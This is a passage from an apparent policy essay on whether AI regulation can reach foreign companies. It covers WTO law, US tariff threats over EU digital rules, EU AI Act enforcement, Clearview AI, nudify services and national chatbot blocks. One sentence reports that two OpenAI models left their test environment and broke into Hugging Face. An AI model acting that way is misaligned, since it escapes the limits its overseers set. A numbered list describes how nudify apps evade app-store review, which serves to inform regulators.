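If a government loses a WTO case and does not comply, the winner may ask permission to withhold trade benefits of equal value, normally in the same industry. The WTO cannot fine the loser or order it to pay damages. Antigua argued that withholding benefits in the same industry was useless to it. It bought travel, transport and insurance from the United States, and restricting those services would mostly have hurt Antiguans. In June 2007 it therefore asked permission to stop protecting American copyrights, patents and trademarks, in addition to restricting services.

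Antigua claimed losses of $3.443 billion a year, while the United States put them at $500,000. Much of the difference came from their assumptions about how the United States would have complied. Antigua assumed that it would have opened its market to all Antiguan gambling companies, while the United States assumed that it would have opened only remote betting on horse races. Most of the arbitrators preferred the American assumption. In December 2007 they set the annual loss at $21 million, about 0.6% of the claim, and allowed Antigua to suspend intellectual property obligations up to that amount.

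### Withdrawing the promise

In May 2007, before the arbitrators reported, the United States announced that it would remove gambling from its schedule. Article XXI of the GATS permits this, but the member must offer to compensate any country whose trade would suffer by opening other industries. In agreements with the European Union, Canada, Japan and others, the United States offered better access to its markets for warehousing, technical testing, research and development, and outgoing international mail, but it reached no agreement with Antigua.

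This route matters for AI because a government that finds it has promised too much can withdraw the promise by compensating the other countries. The compensation may be modest if, as here, those countries never expected to profit much from the promise. Withdrawal does not erase an earlier breach, however, and Antigua kept its award.

Antigua obtained formal permission to retaliate in January 2013 and talked of setting up a website to sell American films, music and software without paying the owners. It has never carried out the plan. The copies would have been legal in Antigua, but other countries would still have treated them as infringing imports. A site with customers abroad would also have needed card payments and a domain name, both of which the United States had already used against Antigua's casinos. Antigua's home market was far too small to yield $21 million a year in copied goods.

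USTR still lists the dispute as "Pending". Wilkinson (2026), in *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming*, reported in August that the United States was still refusing to pay. Antigua wants a cash settlement, but the award sets a limit on retaliation and creates no debt. At $21 million a year, the limits for 2008 to 2025 add up to $378 million. Because the limit is annual, Antigua probably could not carry over the unused amounts and retaliate for the whole sum at once.

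After losing the case, the United States treated offshore operators as it had before. Prosecutors arrested Neteller's founders in January 2007 and seized the poker companies' web addresses in 2011. The penalty was too small to deter such actions, and it depended on Antigua's ability to hurt an economy thousands of times larger than its own.

### Would the GATS cover an AI service?

A country that blocks a foreign AI service breaks a market access promise only if its schedule of trade commitments covers that service. The European Union and the United States entered "None", meaning no limitations, for cross-border supply of computer services, which include data processing, database services and software work. A company that runs a model on its own servers and sells the answers could plausibly claim that this is data processing.

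It would not matter much that nobody sold such a service in 1994. The three American laws in the gambling case predated internet gambling, and the panel read cross-border supply to cover every means of delivery, including the internet. In a 2009 case about Chinese restrictions on publications, the Appellate Body held that China's promise on distributing sound recordings covered music sent electronically, because the scope of the general terms in a schedule can grow with technology.

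It is harder to decide which service an AI company sells. A model that reads X-rays processes data, but it also does some of a radiologist's work, and many countries promised much less on health services than on computing. Tutoring and legal advice raise the same problem. A government defending its rule would argue for the more specific heading, and a general-purpose chatbot might fall under several at once. Tribunals have not settled this, and the gambling case suggests a government should not be too confident in its own reading of its schedule.

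A company that wants access to a model's home market may also cite the zero-quota ruling. A ban on offering any model above a certain level of capability would probably count as a quota of zero, as the Wire Act's ban did. A requirement that every model pass a safety test is different, because any number of suppliers could pass. The GATS covers licensing requirements and technical standards mainly in Article VI, under which governments must administer them reasonably, objectively and impartially. Antigua failed to prove a breach of that article.

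A test can still be hard to distinguish from a ban. A test that no existing model could pass would work as a ban until someone built a model that could. A developer would argue that such a test was in effect a quota, and the government would probably have to rely on Article XIV.

### Source code and local offices

Newer trade agreements have chapters on digital trade that may restrict AI rules more directly. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 bars each country from requiring access to the source code of software from the other two, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling the software. A regulator can still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action if it protects the code from disclosure.

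This clause could obstruct a rule that every developer hand over its model for inspection before release. The exception refers to a *specific* inspection, and a developer could argue that it doesn't cover routine inspection of every product. It is unclear whether a model's parameters count as source code or an algorithm. They are long lists of numbers that training produces, rather than code that programmers write. The agreement defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or getting a result, which describes the parameters less well than the program that runs the model.

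Regulators can often avoid the question by sending a model prompts through its ordinary interface and recording the answers, without seeing its code or parameters. But these tests reveal less than full access would. For instance, a tester with the parameters can retrain the model to see whether its refusals are easy to remove.

In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source code clause in WTO talks on electronic commerce, saying it needed room to regulate large technology companies. The clauses it had already signed stayed in place. A government that might later want to inspect models can ask for a wider exception in new trade agreements, which is easier than defending a broad law under a narrow exception.

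Some trade agreements also forbid governments to require a foreign service company to open a local office. Such an office makes an offshore company easier to regulate, because the government can search it and summon its staff. A law that required foreign AI companies to keep staff in the country could violate such a clause. Governments would then have to rely on the agreement's exceptions or require something less than an office, such as a local agent to receive legal papers, although a strict reading of the clause might forbid that too.

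### How a safety rule could survive a challenge

A rule against models that help people make biological weapons would fit best under the exception for human life and health. The morals and public order exceptions might cover rules against sexual images of children or large-scale fraud. A footnote limits the public order exception to genuine and sufficiently serious threats to a fundamental interest of society.

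The national security defence in Article XIV *bis* lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in listed situations, which include military supply, nuclear materials, and war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia held that tribunals may check whether such an emergency exists. The United States rejects this and maintains that each country judges its own security. A peacetime law on chatbots would be hard to defend under the panel's reading of the article, but if the American reading prevailed, other members would find the law almost impossible to challenge.

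Under the health exception, the government would have to show that its rule contributed to safety, but it would not have to wait for a disaster before acting. In an earlier case about a French ban on asbestos, the Appellate Body let governments choose their own level of protection and rely on respectable minority opinions among scientists. The complaining country could still propose a milder rule. If the government had banned a class of models, for example, the complaining country might suggest licensing them instead, with independent tests and monitoring for misuse. The government would then need evidence that this alternative left more risk than it was willing to accept. That evidence may be fairly easy to provide for open-weight models, since the developer cannot monitor a copy on somebody else's computer.

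The opening clause has been the greater obstacle for governments defending a ban. In 2007 Brazil persuaded the Appellate Body that banning imports of retreaded tyres protected health, because mosquitoes breed in the water that collects in discarded tyres, but it lost because it exempted imports from its South American trading partners. In 2014 the EU showed that its ban on seal products protected public morals, but it lost because of how it had designed and applied an exception for hunting by Inuit communities. In both cases, as in the gambling case, the tribunal accepted the purpose of the ban but objected to an exemption.

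A law that bans foreign AI companions for children but lets domestic companies sell them would have the same weakness. So would a law that requires a safety certificate but lets only local companies use the laboratories that issue it. If a country accepts one ally's safety tests, it should give other countries a fair chance to show that their tests are as good. An exemption for open-weight models or small companies would need a reason related to risk, because helping local industry would be difficult to defend as a reason.

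Size thresholds can fall mostly on companies from one or two countries. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists six companies that the EU's Digital Markets Act treats as "gatekeepers", five of them American and one Chinese. A rule that applied only to models trained with a very large amount of compute would also fall mostly on American and Chinese developers. This does not make the rule discriminatory if the threshold follows the risk, but the government would have a weaker case if its records showed that officials had moved the threshold to spare a local company.

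A government that met all these conditions might still have to defend its rule for years, as the United States did. But its defence would probably be stronger, since few governments have an AI industry with the kind of political protection that horse racing has in the United States.

### A court without judges

Any future case would also have to proceed without the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. It needs three members to hear an appeal, and the United States has blocked all appointments. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* describes the blockade as six years old.

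A WTO panel can still hear a complaint, but the losing government can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The panel's report is then not binding, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Some members, including the EU and China, have agreed to use arbitration among themselves in place of appeals, but the United States has not. It could therefore ignore a complaint against an American AI law more easily than it could ignore Antigua's.

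Other parts of the trade system are also weakening. For decades WTO members renewed a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that this promise has lapsed and members could not agree on a response. The WTO now constrains governments less than it did in 2003 when they act against foreign digital services.

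### Tariff threats over European digital rules

The United States has used tariffs to pressure countries that tax or regulate its technology companies. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 lets the president impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices the government finds "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". American law does not require a WTO ruling first. When the EU challenged the statute, a WTO panel upheld it in a report that members adopted in 2000, but only because the United States had committed to wait for WTO rulings before acting against other members.

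In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider Section 301 investigations of foreign digital taxes and to look at other rules that burdened American companies. Canada gave way first. Trump broke off trade talks with Canada on 27 June 2025 over its digital services tax, and two days later Canada announced it would repeal the tax, just before the first payments were due.

The EU made a trade deal with the United States that July, at Turnberry in Scotland. It accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its goods and agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but did not repeal its digital laws. In September the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump threatened a Section 301 case. In December the US Trade Representative's office warned that it might charge fees to European service companies or restrict them. Its list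 of possible targets included Mistral, France's leading AI developer.

The threats continued while the EU was approving the deal. The European Parliament approved it by 440 votes to 151 in June 2026, with the future of the digital laws still unsettled (Stan, 2026, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*). Later that month, the day after the EU ratified the deal, Trump threatened a 100% tariff over digital services taxes. *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026) describes the threat as applying to any country with such a tax, while Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* limits it to EU countries planning new ones.

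On 21 July, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported calls for a Section 301 investigation of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content. Two days later, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. It found that Google favoured its own services in search results and stopped app developers from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere. *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (Euronews, 2026) reported the US Trade Representative's first response.

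The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation. He predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and that a "substantial" tariff would follow (Superville and Binkley). He had just used the same statute to put new tariffs on more than 60 countries over forced labour, after the Supreme Court struck down his largest earlier tariffs. That made the threat more credible than a social media post alone would have been.

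### What the pressure has changed

Tariffs can do far more damage than Antigua's award. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If trade stayed the same, each additional percentage point of tariff would add about €5 billion a year in duties, roughly six times the Google fine. American importers would pay the duties at first, but European exporters would lose sales or have to cut their prices.

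Those exporters may have nothing to do with technology. Feng (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, reports that Trump threatened French wine and champagne in June over France's 3% digital tax. Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant whom Feng interviewed, considers this the most damaging feature of Section 301, because the retaliation tends to fall in a different field from the original dispute. Antigua wanted to do the same with copyright. But French winemakers can vote, and their government cannot easily tell them that a rule about search results is worth losing their export market.

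By October the bargaining was about tariffs already in force. Penfrat (2026), a digital rights campaigner, quoted a Politico report that the United States would not lower its tariffs on European steel and other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act. The Commission had passed this message to national governments. A month later, Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), also drawing on Politico, described EU leaders as open to a fight with Trump over a digital tax. On 30 November EU trade ministers spoke again with the US Trade Representative, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026).

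The EU has continued to fine American companies despite the threats, but it may have done so more leniently. The €890 million fine was about 0.25% of the $403 billion in annual revenue that Google's parent company reported, and the Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10%. Regulators seldom impose the maximum for a first offence, so a small fine is weak evidence that the threats worked. The Commission also proposed in November 2025 to postpone parts of its AI Act, but European companies had lobbied for a delay too, and nobody outside the Commission can say how much American pressure contributed.

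Most of these threats concerned taxes, competition and online speech. A safety rule that stopped an American company from releasing its best model in Europe could provoke a similar reaction, particularly if the president sympathized with the company. But the rule might be easier to defend to European voters, who might be more willing to risk a trade war over a model that helps people make weapons than over app store fees.

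The gambling case makes the fifth premise look weak when a large market state faces a small host state. Antigua won the legal dispute, but the United States kept its gambling restrictions. The premise is much stronger when the host state is the United States, and smaller market states have the least room to resist, as Canada's retreat suggests. The leading American developers already have the protection of a powerful host state without relocating. A developer that left for a small state to escape American safety rules would lose that protection and have to rely on a government with about as much leverage over the United States as Antigua had.

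## AI laws that apply to foreign companies, and how they are enforced

A law that binds only companies based in the country gives them a reason to leave. The Wire Act avoided this weakness by forbidding betting businesses to take bets across the border, so Jay Cohen's base in Antigua did not protect him. The EU's AI Act similarly applies to companies that offer AI in the EU. A foreign developer can avoid the law only by giving up European customers, or by ignoring it and counting on the EU being unable to collect the fine.

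### What the AI Act requires of foreign developers

Article 2 of the Act covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those providers are established. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments left this rule in place. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for use or distribution in the EU as part of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". The Act therefore covers free chatbots as well as paid ones.

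The Act also applies to foreign companies when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. Yew and colleagues think companies could sidestep this rule. The rule refers to AI systems but not to the models underneath them, so the use of output in the EU does not by itself trigger the Act's duties for models.

A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. Its provider must document how it trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against hackers.

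A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it offers a model there. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers the regulator's questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and explain why to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises models. The regulator therefore has a contact in the EU but few assets it can seize, because the article on fines for models names only providers.

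The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and tell the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. The table gives the largest fines.

| Breach | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
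| Duties for general-purpose models, or refusing the Commission access to one | €15 million or 3% |
| Most duties for high-risk systems, and transparency duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information to national authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

Small and medium-sized companies face whichever amount is *lower*, except for the fines on model providers. A company with €5 million in turnover that runs a banned service risks a fine of at most €350,000. The lower cap makes sense for a start-up that misreads the rules, but it also limits the fines on the kind of small offshore operator that has proved hardest to deter in gambling.

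Enforcement also takes staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National authorities, which supervise most high-risk systems, are further behind. Only eight member states had notified the Commission of a single contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The July amendments postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

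### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever they are based and wherever they sell. That threshold is ten times the EU's. Most of the Act's duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In practice, California can enforce the law only against companies that operate or do business there, which include most of the leading ones. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

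New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that moved its laboratory out of New York would still be subject to the law if it kept serving New Yorkers.

### Models that never enter the market

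A developer that trains a powerful model in a state with few rules and uses it only for its own research is not a provider under the AI Act, which defines providers partly by the act of placing a model on the market. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which could happen during training, but a company with no plans to sell in Europe does not have to do so.

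The harm could still reach Europe. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to 高's report, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. A thief could also steal a model that its developer never meant to release.

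California's law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This covers part of the gap, but only for developers that California can enforce the law against.

Lawmakers could close the gap on paper by making a law apply whenever a company's conduct affects residents, even if the company sells them nothing. European data protection law already does this in some cases, and the Clearview AI case shows how hard such a law is to enforce.

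### Clearview AI and the uncollected fines

Clearview, an American company, collects photographs of faces from public web pages and sells police forces a tool for searching them. It says it has more than 60 billion images. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it nearly €100 million in total for breaking the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

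Clearview had paid none of these fines by April 2025, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by Solomon and the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia. The company appears to have no office, assets or representative in the EU, and no treaty obliges American courts to collect a European regulator's fine. Greece's consulate in New York tried to serve the Greek decision, but nobody from Clearview came to receive it. An Italian government lawyer suggested hiring an American law firm. One Greek official told Solomon that the aim was to "name and shame" and that the regulator did not expect to be paid.

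Clearview's chance of having to pay has been close to zero, so a larger fine would have made little difference. The company did not have to leave its home country, whose government is also a customer, to keep that chance low.

A regulator may still be able to collect a fine that a company has not paid. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that Ireland's data protection regulator has levied about €4.5 billion in fines, mostly on technology companies with European headquarters in Dublin, and has received barely €20 million. A court must confirm an Irish fine before it becomes payable, and appeals take years. But these companies have assets in Ireland that the state can eventually claim, whereas Clearview can avoid paying without appealing.

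Clearview AI did appeal in Britain, where the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal ruled in October 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction, but the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling on 6 October 2025. According to the ICO's summary, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the law covers foreign companies whose processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, as Clearview's did. Selling to foreign police forces did not exempt it.

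Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists three disputed points: whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign governments takes that work outside the law. Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It has maintained that it cannot tell from a photograph what country someone comes from, so removing one country's residents may be impractical. If the regulator wins, it will still need a way to collect the fine and check that the data has been deleted.

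European law has had more effect on Clearview's customers than on the company itself. In 2021 Sweden's data protection regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor for using the service, and the Dutch regulator has warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face penalties. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that Clearview has no British police clients. Police forces are a good target for enforcement because they cannot relocate and seldom want to break the law openly. But pressure on them only stops Europeans from using the database, and Clearview can keep collecting European faces for customers elsewhere.

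Courts in Clearview's home country have had more influence over the company. In 2022 it settled a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing to stop offering its database to most private companies across the United States. An appeals court threw out a later settlement with people whose photographs Clearview had used, partly because of its "meager" benefits (Law360, *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*).

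Europeans are now trying to hold Clearview's managers personally responsible, a method that worked against gambling executives. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. A criminal case, unlike an administrative fine, could expose managers to arrest when they travel in Europe. The Dutch regulator has also looked into whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. Neither step has yet led to a known penalty, and a manager who never visits Europe would face little risk unless the United States agreed to extradition.

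PimEyes, a face search engine open to the public, is a clearer case of jurisdictional arbitrage. It started in Poland, inside the EU, and is now apparently registered in Belize. The company denies that it processes biometric data. IrpiMedia also found smaller face search services that hide their owners, operate from offshore jurisdictions and charge in cryptocurrency.

### Nudify services

The nearest AI counterpart to an offshore casino is a "nudify" service, which turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexual image without that person's consent. These services sell monthly subscriptions or coins that users exchange for images, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*. A company in the British Virgin Islands operates Clothoff, one of the best-known services.

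*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a research institute that studies online harm, identified 181 nudify websites that together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. On 1 April 2026, 163 of them were accessible from Britain, and only two of those checked that users were adults. At the ten most popular sites, 52.4% of traffic came from people who went directly to the address, so removing the sites from search results would not affect most visits.

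San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024. Within a year, ten sites had closed or stopped serving California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. Clothoff was among the defendants, but *Nudify app's plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show* reports that a former employee told Der Spiegel its operators "seem unimpressed by the lawsuit". The operators had bought at least ten other nudify services.

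Clothoff's traffic then grew. Its main domain received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. In the same month, Italy's data protection regulator ordered Clothoff's operator to stop processing Italians' data. Visits to ten leading sites, apparently including Clothoff, rose by only 4% in six months, so some of Clothoff's growth may have come from users of rival sites, including some that the lawsuit closed. As in American poker after 2006, the operator that took the legal threat least seriously was well placed to gain customers.

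Advertising should be a good chokepoint, since new services need to find customers and most large advertising platforms are public companies with reputations to protect. In June 2025, Meta sued the company behind the nudify service CrushAI in Hong Kong to stop it advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Yet Indicator counted at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools on Meta's platforms in the months after 10 September that year. Services can also pay other websites to send them users. One service claims that its partners have earned $2.6 million this way, a figure that Graphika could not verify in *Don't Look at This Photograph*.

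App stores can remove a service quickly, and they also handle its payments. In July 2026 Chiu sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google over 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). California law lets officials and victims pursue companies that knowingly help such services. Apple soon said that it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts (InternetUA, 2026, *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей*). In the letters, Chiu complained that both companies had kept processing payments after almost a year of warnings.

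Operators responded to app store rules by disguising their apps. A WIRED investigation found a network of more than 400 connected apps and domains, many of which posed as language tutors or workout coaches (quoted at length in Tsai, 2026, *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*).

1. The operator submits an app with harmless features, and the store approves it.
2. A user downloads the app, and it sends the operator's server details such as the user's location and language.
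3. The server decides whether to show the harmless version or the sexual one. Having clicked on one of the network's advertisements on Meta appears to be one trigger for the sexual version.
4. The user pays through Apple or Google.

A reviewer who downloads the app without clicking the advertisement may see only the language tutor. The poker companies fooled banks similarly when they disguised deposits as purchases of golf balls. Apple removed 19 of the apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026), and tightened its rules. Tsai, a software developer, doubts that this will help, because the rules already banned such apps and reviewers cannot detect a switch that happens after approval. Apple could retest approved apps by downloading them through the advertisements, as a customer would.

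Nobody has published a measurement of what these actions cost the operators. Indicator estimated in 2025 that 85 nudify sites might together be earning up to $36 million a year. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), an article by a campaigner, cites $3.9 billion in revenue from apps that can make such images. That total includes general-purpose apps such as xAI's chatbot Grok, so it greatly overstates spending on nudifying.

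Losing a supplier of infrastructure can do more damage than losing an advertisement. MrDeepFakes, then the largest website for sharing sexual deepfakes, closed permanently in May 2025. Its operators told users that a "critical service provider" had cut the site off and that data had been lost. Reporters had also been closing in on one of the people behind the site, so that may not be the whole explanation. But the supplier was evidently harder to replace than a deleted app, which an operator can replace with another built from the same template.

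Threats from regulators have persuaded some services to block a country's users. In November 2025, a company behind three popular nudify services withdrew from Australia after a warning from the online safety regulator. Those services had received about 100,000 Australian visits a month. As with Australia's casinos, their former users may have gone to other sites.

In one of the July amendments, the EU has now banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The new prohibitions began to apply on 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026), so it is too early to judge their effect. Unlike a gambling regulator, the Commission cannot offer the operators a licence or steer their users to a legal version. Enforcing the ban will therefore depend on app stores, payment companies and hosts, and on prosecutors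 who can identify the owners.

### National blocks on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Governments have also acted against mainstream chatbots, usually for a few weeks.

| Chatbot and country | Start | Measure | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 31 March 2023 | OpenAI shut out Italian users after a regulator's order | 28 April 2023 |
| DeepSeek, Italy | 30 January 2025 | Order to stop processing Italians' data; the app left Italian app stores | No end date in the order |
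| DeepSeek, South Korea | 15 February 2025 | No new downloads from app stores | 28 April 2025 |
| Grok, Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | Access blocked nationally | 1 February 2026 |
| Grok, Malaysia | 11 January 2026 | Access blocked nationally | 23 January 2026 |

OpenAI had no office in the EU when Italy's data protection regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It still blocked Italian users itself, so no intermediary had to act. Four weeks later it returned with clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. OpenAI wanted to do business across Europe, and regulators in several other countries were beginning to ask the same questions. Despite its cooperation, the Italian regulator fined it €15 million in December 2024, a penalty OpenAI contested.

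The Italian block is also a rare case in which leakage was measured. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of software developers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered within days. Searches for virtual private networks and use of the anonymity network Tor rose at the same time, so many developers probably found a way round the block. Programmers are better at this than most people, and the study does not measure how many ordinary users gave up. But the quick recovery suggests that a national block may not keep skilled users away from a dangerous model.

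DeepSeek, a Chinese company, responded differently to the same Italian regulator, saying that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had already installed it could keep using it, and the website still worked. Blocking an app in these stores is an effective way to limit a service's growth, since most phone users get their apps there and both companies obey local law, but it is much less effective against existing users.

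DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. It admitted that it had neglected Korean privacy law, appointed a local representative and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed after ten weeks. The regulator had asked for changes that DeepSeek could make easily. DeepSeek would have had more reason to resist a demand to withhold a capability from every user.

In early January 2026, people used Grok to undress women and children in photographs on X, Musk's social network. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the Philippines for about a week. In mid-January, X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and would prevent users from generating such images where they were illegal. All three countries then restored access.

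The blocks probably had some influence, but Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general had also opened investigations, and X had much more to lose in those markets. During the Malaysian block, Grok's account on X kept answering users because the government had not blocked X itself. Blocking a chatbot is harder when it is part of a larger service that the government is reluctant to shut down.

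### Products that arrive late in Europe

Large companies have sometimes kept a product out of Europe until they were ready to comply. These withdrawals are usually temporary. Offshore casinos, by contrast, refused to withdraw from markets.

| Product | First public launch | EU launch | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
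| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | 3 months |

Regulation clearly caused some of the delay. Google postponed Bard's European launch after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received enough information, and Meta paused its plans at the same regulator's request. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires it to open parts of its system to competitors, though it had an interest in blaming a law that it wanted the EU to change. Other delays may have had commercial causes. Companies often launch first in English, and a developer short of chips may prefer to limit the number of users.

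All five products reached Europe before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so the delays are weak evidence of how companies will respond to those duties. But the delays show that the largest companies take European law seriously even before anyone fines them. Regulators' leverage comes from the European market, where these companies earn too much to stay away for long and have offices, staff and bank accounts that regulators can reach.

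Withholding a product from Europe protects Europeans from the risks of using it, such as bad medical advice or misuse of their data. It does much less to protect them from an attacker elsewhere who uses the model to spread a virus. A European rule reduces that risk only if the developer changes the model for everyone or other countries adopt similar rules. A developer is more likely to make one safe version for the whole world when separate versions are expensive to maintain. That may be true of tests and safeguards built in during training, but a filter that applies only to users in Europe is easy to add.

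### Free services and the limits of payment blocking

Payment blocking would have done little in the disputes over chatbots, because most people who used ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 paid nothing and DeepSeek offers its chatbot for free. *B*, the revenue lost to blocking, is close to zero for such services because the market state's residents provide almost no revenue. Nudify sites are more vulnerable because they depend on small payments from users.

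However, a free chatbot costs more to run than a free web page because every answer uses compute. A company that cannot earn money in a country therefore loses more as its chatbot becomes more popular there. The money has to come from elsewhere, such as investors, advertisers or customers in other countries. A state can forbid its own companies to advertise on an unlawful chatbot, much as it can forbid its banks to pay an offshore casino. Local advertisers are easy to identify because their names appear in the advertisements.

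This pressure fails when the sponsor wants something other than money from the users. A foreign government might fund a free chatbot to collect data or spread propaganda, and it would not care whether local shops advertised there. Regulators could still have the app removed from stores and the website blocked, but some users would get around these restrictions, as they did in Italy in 2023. The company's running costs would not limit the use of an open-weight model either, because users would supply the hardware.

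## Whether a leading AI developer can move away

To operate outside the United States, World Sports Exchange needed only an Antiguan licence, some computers and about 20 local people to answer telephones and post odds. The argument's first premise is that an AI company can move out of reach in much the same way. This is plausible for a small deployer, as Clothoff's operator in the British Virgin Islands suggests, but a frontier developer is much harder to move. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, disclosed its main commitments and risks in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its filings show in unusual detail what such a company depends on.

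### Chips, power and cloud contracts

Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). By November its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). This is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace of about $17 billion a quarter (Sacra, *Anthropic*, citing the filings).

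A company that rents its computing capacity owns little that it would have to leave behind, but Anthropic must keep paying for its capacity wherever its head office is. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion in total whether or not it uses their capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, though it pays only as they deliver. A developer that left could probably resell some of this capacity while chips are scarce, so it would lose less than the full amount. But all three suppliers are American, and the US government could press them to cut off a developer that had fled, much as the FBI told telephone companies to cut off BetonSports.

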